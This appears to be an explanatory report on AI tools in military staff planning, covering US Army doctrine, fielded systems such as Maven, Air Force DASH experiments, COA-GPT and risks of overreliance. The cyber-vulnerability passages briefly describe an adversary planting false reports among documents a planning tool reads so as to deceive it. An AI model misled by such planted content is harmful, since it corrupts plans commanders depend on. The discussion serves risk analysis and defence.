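# Overreliance, lack of creativity and cyber vulnerability as risks of AI in military planning

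## How military staffs plan and where AI enters

Military planning turns a mission into an order that units can carry out. The commander's staff does most of this work. Officers for intelligence, operations, logistics and other specialties gather information, work out what the force could do and present options to the commander, who decides. The United States and its NATO allies now give these staffs AI systems that summarise intelligence, propose and compare plans, play the enemy in war games and draft orders. Such a system counts as a planning tool if it helps with the analysis or writing but issues no orders itself.

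Headquarters divide their labour because no commander can absorb everything that bears on an operation. Each staff section handles one part of the information and passes its judgement upward. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, AI has begun to do the work for which armies created these sections.

### The seven steps

The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process, and other forces use close equivalents. *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, takes junior leaders through its seven steps. Field Manual 5-0 now holds the official doctrine, as Kuczynski notes in *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023), but the steps are the same.

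Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a force of a few thousand soldiers, to seize a road bridge by dawn on the third day so that the division's tanks can cross the river. An enemy battalion holds the far bank, with a reserve an hour's drive away.

In the first step, receipt of mission, the commander alerts the staff, and the executive officer, who runs the staff, divides the available time among the remaining steps. The staff sends the battalions a short warning order so they can start moving or scouting before a plan exists.

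In mission analysis, the second step, the staff reads the division's order and separates the tasks it states from those it implies. Seizing the bridge, for instance, implies finding and removing any explosives on it. The intelligence officer studies the enemy, the ground and the weather. Other officers look for shortages, and the staff writes down its assumptions, such as that the enemy would rather destroy the bridge than lose it. The commander then states the purpose of the operation and gives guidance for the planning. The staff also sets its criteria for judging plans before any plan exists, because that removes one source of bias.

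Each section brings its running estimate to this work and to every later step. The estimate is a continuous assessment of whether the operation is going as the commander intends and whether the section can support what comes next. It should interpret the section's figures, but Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues complain in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, an Army paper on large-scale combat operations, that staffs often brief raw data and leave commanders without the knowledge they need to decide. At the bridge, "six bridging vehicles, four working" is raw data. The commander needs to hear something more like "if the enemy destroys the span, the engineers can lay one replacement by noon, so the brigade should ask the division for a second set now."

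The third step produces courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission, each in outline with a sketch map. The brigade's staff might propose a night attack straight down the road, a boat crossing upstream to take the bridge from behind, and a helicopter landing on the far bank with armour driving up to join it. Each course must be feasible with the time, space and resources available; acceptable, meaning that the gain justifies the losses and risk; suitable to the commander's intent; clearly different from the others; and complete. The Center for Army Lessons Learned recommends brainstorming, which takes time and imagination but yields the widest choice. It also warns against the common shortcut of developing one good plan and adding weak alternatives to fill out the list.

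Course of action analysis, or war-gaming, is the fourth step and tests each candidate plan separately. The operations officer plays the brigade, and the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. Each turn follows a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction. For example, the boats cross upstream, the enemy sends its reserve down the river road, and the brigade tries to block the road with artillery. If the artillery is out of range, the staff changes or drops the plan. The executive officer referees, and staff members are not supposed to defend a plan just because they wrote it.

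The staff does not compare the courses with one another until the fifth step. It often uses a decision matrix, which scores each course on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. Suppose scores run from 1 to 3, with higher being better, and low casualties has a weight of 2 and simplicity a weight of 1. A boat crossing that scores 3 for casualties and 1 for simplicity totals 7, while a frontal attack that scores 1 and 3 totals 5. If the two weights are swapped, the frontal attack wins by 7 to 5. Choosing the scores and weights takes judgement, and the commander has the final say on the weights.

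In the sixth step, the commander may choose a course of action, alter it, or reject them all and send the staff back to the third step. The commander also states how much risk to accept, and needs approval from higher command for any risk that could endanger the division's own mission. In the seventh step, the operations section writes the main text of the order, the other sections add annexes on their fields, and the executive and operations officers check that the parts agree with each other and with the division's intent.

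This planning often takes more time than a unit has. Army trainers see staffs skip steps when they run short of time, and most of the trainers think that skipping steps often degrades the mission. Much of AI's appeal in a headquarters comes from this shortage of time.

### Optimisers, language models and agents

Optimisation software is the oldest kind of planning tool. A person enters a goal and a set of limits, and the program searches for the best arrangement within them. For the bridge, it might work out which convoys should take which roads so that fuel reaches the riverbank soonest. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the United States developed one such program, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, in the late 1980s to plan the movement of people and supplies. The answer is only as good as the goal and limits entered. If nobody has entered that a road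 floods in spring, the program will plan as if the road were open.

A large language model is an AI system that has learned from large bodies of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. They suit staff work because much of it involves text, and an officer can ask a question in ordinary English without first reducing the problem to numbers. But a fluent answer may not be based on any calculation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present wrong information with confidence and invent justifications for it.

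An agent is software that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on other systems. Most current agents have a language model at their core. An agent asked to keep the logistics estimate current might query the maintenance database, find that two bridging vehicles have broken down, rerun the convoy schedule and show the logistics officer a new draft. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes have no effect until someone uses its output, an agent may already have wrongly altered a schedule or a database by the time anyone reads about it.

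Real products mix these types, and armed forces usually promise a human in the loop for all of them, meaning that a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The planning process already includes such a check, because a course of action becomes an order only when the commander approves it. But smaller outputs, such as a summary of the enemy's strength on the far bank, shape the plan long before it reaches the commander, and the officer who first handles them may be the only person who checks them.

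### Where staffs use AI in the process

One American brigade has tried AI across most of the planning process. The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division trained language models on joint, Army and division doctrine and gave each staff section its own bots (Breaking Defense, 2026). In mission analysis, such a bot can condense a long order from higher headquarters or answer a question about doctrine. Three officers from the brigade's staff, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how AI helped write orders at the end of the process during an exercise in Louisiana. Within thirty minutes, an AI tool turned a transcript of what the staff had said into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The brigade completed three orders in the exercise, each in roughly twenty-three hours. The officers were reporting on their own trial, in which the tool wrote up thinking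 that people had already done.

The use of AI in the middle of the process, when staffs develop courses of action, is more contested. The same brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that his staff did not use AI for this step because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Others are building tools to do it. Army Research Laboratory scientists have designed COA-GPT, an experimental platform meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. That speed is a design goal and does not show whether the resulting plans are good.

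The Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth has experimented with AI in war-gaming. Instructors and students there used language models to help analyse courses of action, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) presents the experiment as a pattern for the wider force. In one such exercise, described in Hauck's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (2026), the AI generated the enemy's reactions, and groups of officers then met to review and validate them. In the bridge example, the AI would take over part of the intelligence officer's role of playing an opponent who tries to win.

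Software also compares some options. In public demonstrations of the Pentagon's Maven system, a user with a target in view can rank the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel. This choice is much narrower than one between a boat crossing and a helicopter landing, but both involve scoring options against criteria.

### Systems in service in late 2026

Maven Smart System is the most established of the American systems. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main software integrator is the data company Palantir. The platform combines intelligence feeds, friendly positions and targeting tools in one map-based display. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists deliberate planning and generative AI among the system's baseline functions. A former technology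 chief of the programme, cited by CSIS, says language models in Maven can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude has powered these functions, but a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 put its continued use there in doubt.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's rough figure of 80,000 users for 2026 extrapolates from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. Every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters for a region or function, already used the system by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo that month, the deputy defence secretary called for Maven to become a formal programme with its own place in the budget by the end of the fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face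 ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

GenAI.mil has broader, more everyday uses. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) opened the site on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, as it announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). (The Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War.) According to the CDAO (2026), more than 1.6 million personnel used the site in its first six months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it. The department added ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026 (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified work, including planning and logistics, so a brigade's classified attack plan does not belong there, though much of the material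 that feeds into the plan might.

The Department of War unveiled Agent Network, the newest of the three, on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. It also describes testing and operational evaluation as still to come, which suggests that the programme is just starting.

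NATO's own version of Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, is cleared for the alliance's classified network and can run models from France's Mistral and America's Meta, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). In one 2026 exercise it automated the opposing force's responses. South Korea's public work is at an earlier stage. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design that would cover planning from the first study of the battlefield to the commander's choice. They add that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any country's system is.

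That caution applies even more to China. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, the Belfer Center notes, and Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps, according to War on the Rocks. Yet two experts told Desmarais, in *AI on the battlefield*, that no public information shows that China has integrated AI into its military at all. Both accounts can be true, because a tender or a university experiment is evidence of what an army wants but provides little evidence of what its staffs use.

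### Three risks

The first risk is overreliance, in which staff accept a tool's output when they should have checked or rejected it. The second is that plans lose originality and moral judgement as machines supply more of their content. The third is that AI gives an adversary new ways to corrupt or disable planning.

Overreliance, lack of creativity and cyber vulnerability are different faults and call for different evidence. Overreliance is a fault in the user's trust. If the tool wrongly reports that a bridge will bear tanks, and the engineer passes the figure on unread, the plan can fail without any enemy interference, however inventive it is. A loss of creativity or moral judgement is a fault in the content of plans, and careful checking may not reveal it. Every figure could be right while all three courses of action are variations on the attack that the defenders expect, or treat the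 town at the far end of the bridge as mere terrain. Cyber vulnerability gives an enemy an opening to plant a false report among the documents that the tool reads, or to cut the brigade's network on the night of the attack. These faults can compound, because a planted report does the most damage in a headquarters where nobody questions the tool's summary.

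## How good machine-made plans are

Whether a staff relies too much on a planning tool depends on how often the tool is right. An officer who accepts nine in ten of a tool's plans is far too trusting if half the plans are unworkable, but may be right to do so if nearly all are sound and the officer's own plans fail more often. The fullest public figures on the question come from a series of US Air Force experiments, and they are favourable to the machines. Reports from Army exercises and classrooms are less favourable, partly because the staffs there used different tools for a different kind of work.

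### The DASH experiments of 2025

The Air Force calls the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, software teams work alongside military operators to build prototype tools for one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and other forces during an operation. Battle managers have minutes to plan, while the brigade at the bridge has a day or more.

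DASH-1 took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, to set a baseline, and then through a similar scenario with the prototypes, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The Air Force claimed afterwards that AI had made planning seven times as fast without increasing the number of mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, because the crews had already worked through one scenario before they used the prototypes.

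For DASH-2, in July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to work out which available weapon system would best destroy a given target. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the programme, told reporters that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools had produced ten in about eight seconds. That is roughly 400 times the rate. But not all of the machine-made plans would have worked. Breaking Defense reports that the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the kind of sensor needed in particular weather. General Claude attributed the errors to the developers having had only two weeks to write the software.

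The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favorable account, in which the software was about as accurate as the human crews and generated 30 times as many options. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

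These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A tool as accurate as a human crew could still produce flawed plans often if the crews' own plans were often flawed. The 70% figure is more informative, since it means that three in ten of that tool's recommendations were invalid. The figure of more than 90% is a projection for a corrected version of the tool. The volume of output also makes checking difficult. If 30% of the 6,000 solutions produced in an hour were invalid, 1,800 would be bad, and a person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check all 6,000.

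DASH-3 followed in September 2025 and came closest to planning in the ordinary sense. American, Canadian and British operators had to produce whole courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, refuelling and jamming each needed. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose home base was damaged, and others were obscure, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success.

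In one experiment, the best AI tool produced its plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. The figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release that quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that ran the experiment. Ohlund also said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output presented as sound. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the machine's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good place to start.

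### What 97% viability means

The 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for human performance in general. Choosing the best tool after scoring makes it look better than it is. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Henley doesn't report the tools' average, how many plans the graders judged, or whether they knew which plans came from software.

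The winning company had also done a great deal of work beforehand. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that it had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written material into something its software could use. The tool's time of under a minute excludes this work. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to do it during the operation, as reports arrive late, in different formats and sometimes contradicting one another.

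Weather was largely missing from DASH-3 because the simulation could not fully include it. The organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The one error that Claude described from DASH-2 concerned weather, so the 97% score in DASH-3 does not show that developers had fixed that fault.

The human score of 48% does not measure how well an experienced staff performs at its own job. Ohlund's team deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure, with an hour for problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of the performance data they knew from their real networks. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read in the briefing, which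 the best software did not. The test still has some value, since wars also produce unfamiliar problems under pressure.

The most important caveat is what "viable" meant. According to War on the Rocks, the graders asked essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. At the bridge, a boat crossing is viable if the brigade has enough boats, the current is slow enough and the troops can reach the bank before dawn. The brigade could still lose if the enemy's reserve drives up the river road and is waiting at the landing site. The staff would discover that only in war-gaming, the next step. In the framework that Ohlund's team uses, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute, and he told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

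Even with these caveats, DASH-3 is evidence that software can do part of a planner's job better than people. Planners have to fit aircraft, fuel, routes and timings together, and under stress they lose track of some of the constraints. An officer who had clean data and refused a good tool's help with this work would probably produce worse plans. The experiment gives much less reason to trust the same tool with messy data or to judge what the enemy will do.

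### Experiments in 2026

The Air Force then connected the tools. In May 2026 it ran a two-week experiment called MASH, in which six companies and a military team built software for three successive tasks. Henley describes the sequence in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. One tool recommends actions the force could take against a target. Another ranks the weapons or other capabilities suited to each action. A third adds the support each pairing of action and capability would need, producing a course of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passes the data from one company's tool to the next.

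Chaining tools in this way can multiply their errors. Suppose that each of the three is right nine times in ten and that their mistakes are independent. All three will be right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the remaining cases will contain an error unless a person or a later tool catches it. The real rates for MASH are not public. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the results were still being analyzed but that early trends showed a large gain in speed.

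Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The laboratory's lead for the experiment also saw the number and quality of plans rise sharply in the second week. By then the developers had changed the tools in response to the operators' comments, and the operators had had a week's practice, so the improvement was not due to the software alone. The operators who evaluated the tools had also helped to shape them.

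Another DASH experiment later in 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* concentrates on operators' workload and faster ways to buy software. War on the Rocks was still relying on the DASH-3 figures for plan quality in late summer 2026.

### How COA-GPT works, and its 2024 test

The Air Force did not name the companies in DASH-3, so outsiders cannot examine how their tools produced their answers. COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's experimental planner, is easier to inspect because Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published the instructions they gave the model as well as the results.

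COA-GPT is a set of instructions for a general-purpose language model. The 2024 version used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, or a related model that could also read images. The researchers did not retrain either model, but put everything it needed into the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers. A fixed part of the prompt contains an instruction to assist a military commander and a few lines of doctrine on attack, defence and forms of manoeuvre such as envelopment. It also limits the model to two orders. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or engage one particular enemy unit.

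The user then adds the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and coordinates of every friendly and enemy unit. Within seconds the model returns one or more courses of action, each with a name, a strategy summary and one order for every friendly unit. The summary must explain why the plan meets the Army's criteria for a course of action, except completeness, though the explanation might not be based on any calculation.

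Software draws the plan on a map as arrows. The user types corrections in ordinary English, and the model revises the plan until the user approves it. A simulator then runs the approved plan several times and counts the points and losses.

The researchers ran the test in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for every unit that crossed and every enemy unit destroyed, with 10 deducted for every friendly unit lost or driven back over a bridge. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and the simulator ran each plan ten times.

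On average, the text-only version of COA-GPT outscored all the earlier AI systems even without human corrections. One of those systems had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. The best version of COA-GPT, with corrections, scored 3.4% below a human expert who played the same scenario 15 times.

Some of the credit belongs to the people who supplied the tactical ideas in the corrections. The corrections were two fixed instructions to the model, the same for every plan. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to leave one bridge to the scouts and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery.

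COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because each of its units followed a single order from start to finish, while the human expert and the other systems could redirect units throughout the battle. These losses had less effect on its scores because a plan lost no points for trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit, an exchange a brigade commander might not accept.

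The enemy in the test hardly reacted. Its ground units took up fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, while its aviation unit flew a set patrol. Because the game plays out in nearly the same way each time, the fifty runs for each version were closer to a test of five plans than of fifty. The models behind COA-GPT are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The test did show that a general-purpose model could turn a list of units and a description of a map into usable orders within seconds.

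### Evidence from Fort Polk and the Army War College

The 101st Airborne's 3rd Brigade drafted its orders with AI during its exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. In an account for the Modern War Institute, its staff officers say the tools did well at clerical work. Using a tool that pulled tasks, limits and deadlines out of the division's order, the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. The executive officer also had AI write difficult questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

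The tools made mistakes that would have mattered in combat. They gave units the wrong designations, reversed phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement) and invented plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. Some travel-time calculations were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. At the bridge, where the enemy's reserve is an hour's drive away, an error of that size could decide whether the brigade blocks the road in time.

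The section chiefs caught these errors, which the officers credit to training and discipline. The officers do not say how many errors there were, and they could not have counted any that everyone missed. The brigade's experience at Fort Polk also does not show whether AI can devise a good plan, because the brigade did not let AI do that step. Its officers consider it the commander's responsibility to decide where to attack and how much risk to take, however good the software is.

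*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports on a week-long classified war game in May 2025, in which teams at the US Army War College asked Donovan, a language-model system from Scale AI, for plans. The results were poor. When players asked how long a movement would take, Donovan gave a guess based on its data instead of calculating the answer. It also reasoned badly about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It did not retain earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory. The licence contract did not allow the government to fund repairs, so Donovan's performance did not improve.

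*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how the college tried again in July 2025, in a war game set in the Pacific, with Donovan running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but did not account for the limits on available resources. The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

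This result appears to be the opposite of DASH-3's, where the best tool was strongest at keeping plans within their limits. The results probably differ because the two tools had little in common except that both are called AI. The DASH-3 winner was purpose-built software that took fuel, time and routes into account and worked from data its makers had cleaned. Donovan was a general assistant that answered in text. A language model can pass its arithmetic to a separate program, but Donovan did not do so in the May game. A staff therefore cannot use either result to decide whether to trust a different planning tool.

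Earlier in July, a class of Army strategists used Donovan in an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack on the United States. Their policy proposals left out Taiwan, which the instructor considered a serious omission, and Donovan never pointed it out. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI, because it works from patterns in past data, cannot reason its way to a consideration that nobody has given it.

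One exercise cannot support such a general claim. The students also missed Taiwan, but that does not mean people are incapable of thinking of it. The result does show that a machine will not always fill the gap in a group's thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and acknowledge that the technology has already advanced. The findings also come from one college, and Wilcox is an author of both accounts, so the accounts do not independently confirm each other.

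### Why plan quality is hard to measure

More experiments would solve only part of the problem. Validating a model means comparing its predictions with what happens, which works well when the predictions rest on physics. Engineers can calculate where a shell will land or how long a convoy will take to reach a river, then check by firing the shell or driving the route. Models of battles and campaigns, however, have to predict what people will do. Few tactical or operational models of this kind have ever been adequately validated, according to research cited in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024).

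Weather forecasters have long records, good instruments and well-understood physical laws, yet they can predict reliably only about a week ahead. The brigade has none of these advantages when it tries to predict what an enemy commander will do. Whether he blows up the bridge at the first shot or waits for permission depends on his orders, his nerve and what he believes is happening, most of which the brigade cannot observe.

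No amount of data would remove all of this uncertainty. After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, an observer can be confident that heads comes up half the time but still cannot predict the next toss. An enemy is harder to predict than a coin because he tries to mislead the person making the prediction. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors.

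The outcome of a military operation provides little evidence of how good the plan was. A commander carries out one plan, so nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have gone. The result also depends on more than the plan, such as luck or whether the enemy runs away. Viability is the quality that experimenters can grade, because much of it depends on distances, fuel and time.

Language models may also give different answers to the same question. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They described a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, asked the model what the president should do, and collected 20 answers to the same prompt. They repeated this 20 times for each model.

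For each of the 190 possible pairs of the twenty answers, the researchers calculated a similarity score, B, by matching the words of one answer to the words closest in meaning in the other. They measured inconsistency as the average of 1 − B over all the pairs. Two identical texts score 0, and two unrelated ones score about 1. To interpret scores in between, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the wording similar gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning.

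All five models' answers varied far more than differences in wording could explain, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Even at a temperature of zero, most of the models could give different answers when the researchers rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, and the differences could be larger than those randomness had produced.

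These were 2024 models, and newer ones may be more consistent. Variety can also be useful, since a staff wants several distinct courses of action and two different recommendations may both be good. But a single answer is weak evidence of a tool's quality, because the next officer to ask may get a different plan. Testers therefore need to grade many answers to the same problem, with the question worded in several ways, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

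## Overreliance: what it means and what experiments show

Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when the user should have checked or rejected it at the time, regardless of what happens later. An engineer who reports a tool's load rating for a bridge without checking it has relied on the tool too much, even if the rating is correct. If a staff carefully checks a machine-made plan and then loses the battle, its trust in the tool may still have been appropriate.

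A simple calculation makes "should" more precise. Suppose a share f of a tool's outputs is flawed, a check catches a share c of those flaws, and each flaw that gets through does an amount of harm L. A check then prevents f × c × L of harm on average, and it is worth making when that exceeds the harm caused by the time it takes. If a ration convoy's arrival time is slightly wrong, the harm is small and a quick look is enough. If the division's tanks are about to drive onto the bridge, L is so large that the engineer should check the load rating even when the tool is rarely wrong.

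### Justified trust, bias, aversion and skill loss

When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the US Navy pilot monitors the launch and stays off the stick. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even an elite pilot can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make the machine safer. The pilot's trust is justified because the launch is a narrow task that the computer performs in much the same way each time, whereas a military staff plans an attack on a particular bridge only once.

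Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define it as relying on an AI aid more than its reliability warrants. The bias can lead to errors of omission or commission. Staff make an error of omission if the tool's summary of the far bank leaves out a minefield and nobody looks for one. They make an error of commission if they take the river road because the tool recommends it, although a scout has just reported it flooded. Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance. Fatigue is another, since an exhausted officer may sign anything, whether a machine or a captain wrote it.

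Algorithm aversion, the opposite of overreliance, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. An officer who sees the tool get one travel time wrong may calculate every route by hand from then on, and make more mistakes than the tool would have. Both faults can exist in the same headquarters. The intelligence section might accept bad summaries while the logistics section rejects sound convoy schedules, and a survey of the whole staff would miss both problems because the average level of trust would look reasonable.

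Skill loss means that a person gets worse at doing a task unaided because a machine usually does it. It can happen without overreliance. For example, a pilot who rightly leaves every launch to the computer may get worse at launching by hand. Skill loss leads to overreliance when people lose the skill they need to spot the tool's errors.

### Why people accept flawed output

When a captain hands in a muddled paragraph, the executive officer suspects that the captain was rushed or did not understand the problem. A language model's prose lacks this warning sign because it can be equally clear whether the figures behind it are right or wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, expect people to skip their own reasoning when an answer arrives quickly, reads well and seems authoritative. Donovan's flawed plan looked sound to the players in the Army War College's Pacific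 war game.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases overreliance, as might be expected when people have less time to check. In Horowitz and Kahn's test, people changed their answers on an AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined less time with pictures that hid more of the aircraft, and they always came last. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people given only 30 seconds for each puzzle did not consult a chatbot more often or accept more of its wrong answers, but they got fewer puzzles right, with or without its help.

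Workload is a separate problem, because people can run out of attention even when no single deadline is tight. A former US deputy assistant secretary of defense, writing in Just Security's *AI’s Hidden National Security Cost*, recalls days with as many as thirteen meetings between eight and four, when she could often read the papers for a meeting only on the walk there. Someone that busy can check a few things at most, and probably won't check a tool that has been right all week. Kahn points out that requiring a person to approve every output can add to the load.

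Interface design affects what users see first and how much work it takes to disagree. If a screen shows one recommended course of action above an "accept" button, agreeing is the easiest choice. Listing the plan's assumptions beside the map makes it easier to question them. The way an AI system is described also matters, though perhaps not much. Horowitz and Kahn described the same AI adviser to some people as extensively tested and trained and to others as still in testing. The favourable description made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers.

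The last cause is that a plan is harder to check for someone who did not build it. Officers who spend a night planning the boat crossing know that it depends on the current staying below a certain speed, and they remember why they rejected the landing site downstream. A reviewer sees only the finished plan. The reviewer can spot a wrong unit name on the page, but finding a missing fuel allowance requires redoing part of the work that the tool was supposed to save. According to research cited by Just Security, generative AI shifts professional work from gathering information and solving problems to verifying and integrating the AI's output.

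### When a better tool is safer despite less checking

People tend to check a tool less as it improves. Whether this is dangerous depends on how quickly the tool's flaws decrease compared with how quickly people stop checking for them.

Suppose 30% of a mediocre tool's plans are flawed, and reviewers who know its reputation catch 80% of the flawed plans. If f is the share of plans that are flawed and c is the share of those that reviewers catch, the share of all plans that are flawed and get through is f(1 − c), which is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. The staff then receives a better tool, and only 3% of its plans are flawed. The reviewers get used to the tool being right and catch only 20% of the flawed plans, so the share that gets through is 0.03 × 0.80, or 2.4%.

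The reviewers are much less vigilant than before and now miss 80% of flaws, up from 20%. Fewer bad plans reach the commander, however, because the flaw rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Even if the reviewers stopped checking, 3% of plans would reach the commander with flaws, half the original figure. A low catch rate therefore does not by itself show that a headquarters is worse off with AI.

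The comparison can reverse if the staff also produces more plans. In the DASH-2 experiment, human staff produced three courses of action and the tools produced ten. If each of three plans has a 6% chance of containing an undetected flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one plan contains such a flaw is 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%. For ten plans at 2.4% each, it is 1 − 0.976¹⁰, or about 22%. The commander will carry out only one plan, but a flaw can make a plan more attractive. For example, a plan that leaves out refuelling will look faster than the others and score better in the decision matrix.

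The better tool's advantage can also reverse if its remaining errors are more serious. Reviewers and developers tend to remove obvious mistakes first, so the errors left in a good tool may be subtle ones that affect central parts of the plan. Suppose each error that reviewers miss does one unit of harm with the old tool and five with the new one. Average harm per plan then doubles, from 0.06 to 0.12. With these numbers, the better tool does more harm on average once its missed errors are more than two and a half times as harmful as the old tool's.

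A tool's average error rate is almost irrelevant when an enemy can deliberately cause errors. The tool may be wrong in only 3% of ordinary cases, but an opponent who knows how to deceive it will create a case it gets wrong. If reviewers catch only 20% of these errors, four in five deceptions would get through, compared with one in five if they catch 80%.

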